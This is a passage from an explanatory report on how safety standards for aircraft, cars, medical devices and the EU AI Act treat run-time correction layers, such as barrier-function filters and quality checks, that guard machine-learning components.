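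The filter relies on a barrier function $h(x)$, which is zero or more in every safe state $x$ and limits how quickly the vehicle can approach the edge of the safe region. If the network proposes the command $u_{net}$, a basic version of the filter chooses

$$u = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{net} \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a fence and can set its speed instantly. With $h$ as the distance to the fence and $\alpha$ as 0.5 per second, the speed can be at most half the distance per second. Ten metres away, a proposed 8 metres per second becomes 5, and two metres away the limit is 1. The robot never reaches the fence, whatever the network proposes. A real vehicle takes time to slow down, so its barrier function also has to account for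 its speed and brakes.

The handbook assumes that the developer verifies the controller and the vehicle directly. With the filter, the argument has three parts: a simpler set of properties for the controller, a set for the filter, and a simpler set for the vehicle. Rowanhill and colleagues went through two sections of the handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the listed methods:

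- Criterion 14.3.3 requires the developer to evaluate whether the software contributes to hazards. The filter satisfies it only in part, because it covers only the hazards that its constraints prevent.
- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all functions of the system. Here they found no limit to the argument, since keeping to the constraints is a main requirement of the control function.

For these criteria they replaced the usual verification with an assurance argument. By their count it requires 51 pieces of evidence, although their table of evidence types adds up to 55. The largest groups are 11 proofs and mathematical analyses, eight analyses of requirements, and eight checks on the inputs to simulations. The developer has to show, for example, that the vehicle model is accurate enough, that the barrier functions follow correctly from the safety constraints, and that the filter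 can satisfy all of them at once. The developer still has to test the network in ordinary simulations of representative and extreme scenarios.

The study is useful evidence that an existing set of criteria allows a run-time layer, with partial credit for hazard prevention. It does not show that an airworthiness authority would agree, because the architecture is abstract rather than a particular aircraft, the views are not an official position, and the analysis omits other important sections, including those on systems and control behaviour. The network also outputs commands rather than classes, so a correction layer for a classifier would need a separate argument that the permitted classes lead to safe motion.

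### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, rates each safety requirement from A to D by its automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), with D the strictest. Below A is QM, for ordinary quality management. A developer can split a requirement across two independent elements:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D and QM, C and A, or B and B |
| C | C and QM, or B and A |
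| B | B and QM, or A and A |
| A | A and QM |

The D and QM split suits a run-time layer best. The checker meets level D, and the classifier needs only ordinary quality management for that requirement. But each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the developer must show that a common cause, such as a shared sensor or power supply, will not disable both. The split does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

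A lidar checker that finds only objects taller than half a metre cannot satisfy the requirement "do not drive into a pedestrian" on its own, because a pedestrian may have fallen. That requirement therefore cannot be split between the classifier and the checker. The developer can write a narrower requirement for obstacles taller than half a metre and split that, but the classifier then keeps full responsibility for everything smaller.

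ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. A network that misreads a snow-covered sign may be working as its developers trained it. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from limits in a function's specification or performance, or from foreseeable misuse. The Uber car in Tempe discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions because its software was designed to, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 addresses.

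The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A developer can use a run-time layer to make a known hazardous scenario safe, but has to show that it does by testing the whole function. The developer cannot assume that the layer also handles scenarios nobody has thought of. To address these, the developer has to search and test, with the classifier included in every test, until there is enough evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

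ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It calls for safety requirements specific to the learnt element, suitable data, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. That argument can include measures outside the model, so a developer can cite a run-time monitor but has to explain which of the model's weaknesses it compensates for.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case and sets no fixed test that every vehicle must pass. It also calls for safety performance indicators, so corrections and missed objects recorded on the road can be evidence for or against the case. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues that certification frameworks in general still need to recognise such run-time evidence as a legitimate complement to traditional verification. The United Nations regulation on automated driving makes the safety case a requirement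 rather than a recommendation. The manufacturer must justify the safety of the whole system to the approval authority, so the credit given to a correction layer depends on the quality of the manufacturer's argument and is not a fixed amount.

### Guidance across sectors

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, connects AI to functional safety in any industry. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second class also needs further measures, which the developer can identify. No known measures are enough for the third. The report also grades how AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to being so well separated that it cannot affect safety.

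The measures in TR 5469 include a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits and a mechanism that switches to a backup. These can support the use of a network in the second class. They can also move the safety function out of the network, in which case the supervisor has to meet the ordinary functional safety standard. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives advice and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to provide requirements.

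### An eye-disease classifier that rejects poor images

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first authorised device of its kind to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The program gives no diagnosis if the photographs are not good enough. Otherwise, it either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

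The FDA's decision relied on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 with a usable result and a reference diagnosis, the program referred 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease, or 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%.

The quality check limits the claim to images of the quality on which the study measured the program's accuracy. It does not ensure a correct answer, since the program accepted the photographs in all 25 cases it missed. The FDA assessed the check and the classifier as one device. Its rules for this type of device require clinical performance data, so rejecting more photographs could not have replaced the clinical study. They also require a programme to train operators in taking good photographs.

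Rejection also has much milder consequences here than in a moving vehicle. About 4% of the patients received no result, and a clinic can photograph them again or refer them to a specialist. The delay is usually harmless if someone follows up, so the device's safety depends partly on the clinic.

Medical device developers also have to manage risk under ISO 14971. Draft guidance on machine learning, described in iTeh Standards' *Medical devices*, adds controls for problems such as unrepresentative data, overfitting and changes in performance after release. It does not change the standard's core requirements.

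### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats many learnt safety components as high-risk systems, and a run-time layer can help meet three of its requirements for them. A high-risk system must be robust against errors and faults, and the Act names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It must record events automatically, which a correction log can help with. People must be able to oversee it and intervene. Even with a run-time layer, the developer still has to meet the requirements for data quality and declare the system's accuracy.

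The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems take effect for aircraft and cars mainly through each sector's own rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies the requirements directly to medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed them. Systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028.
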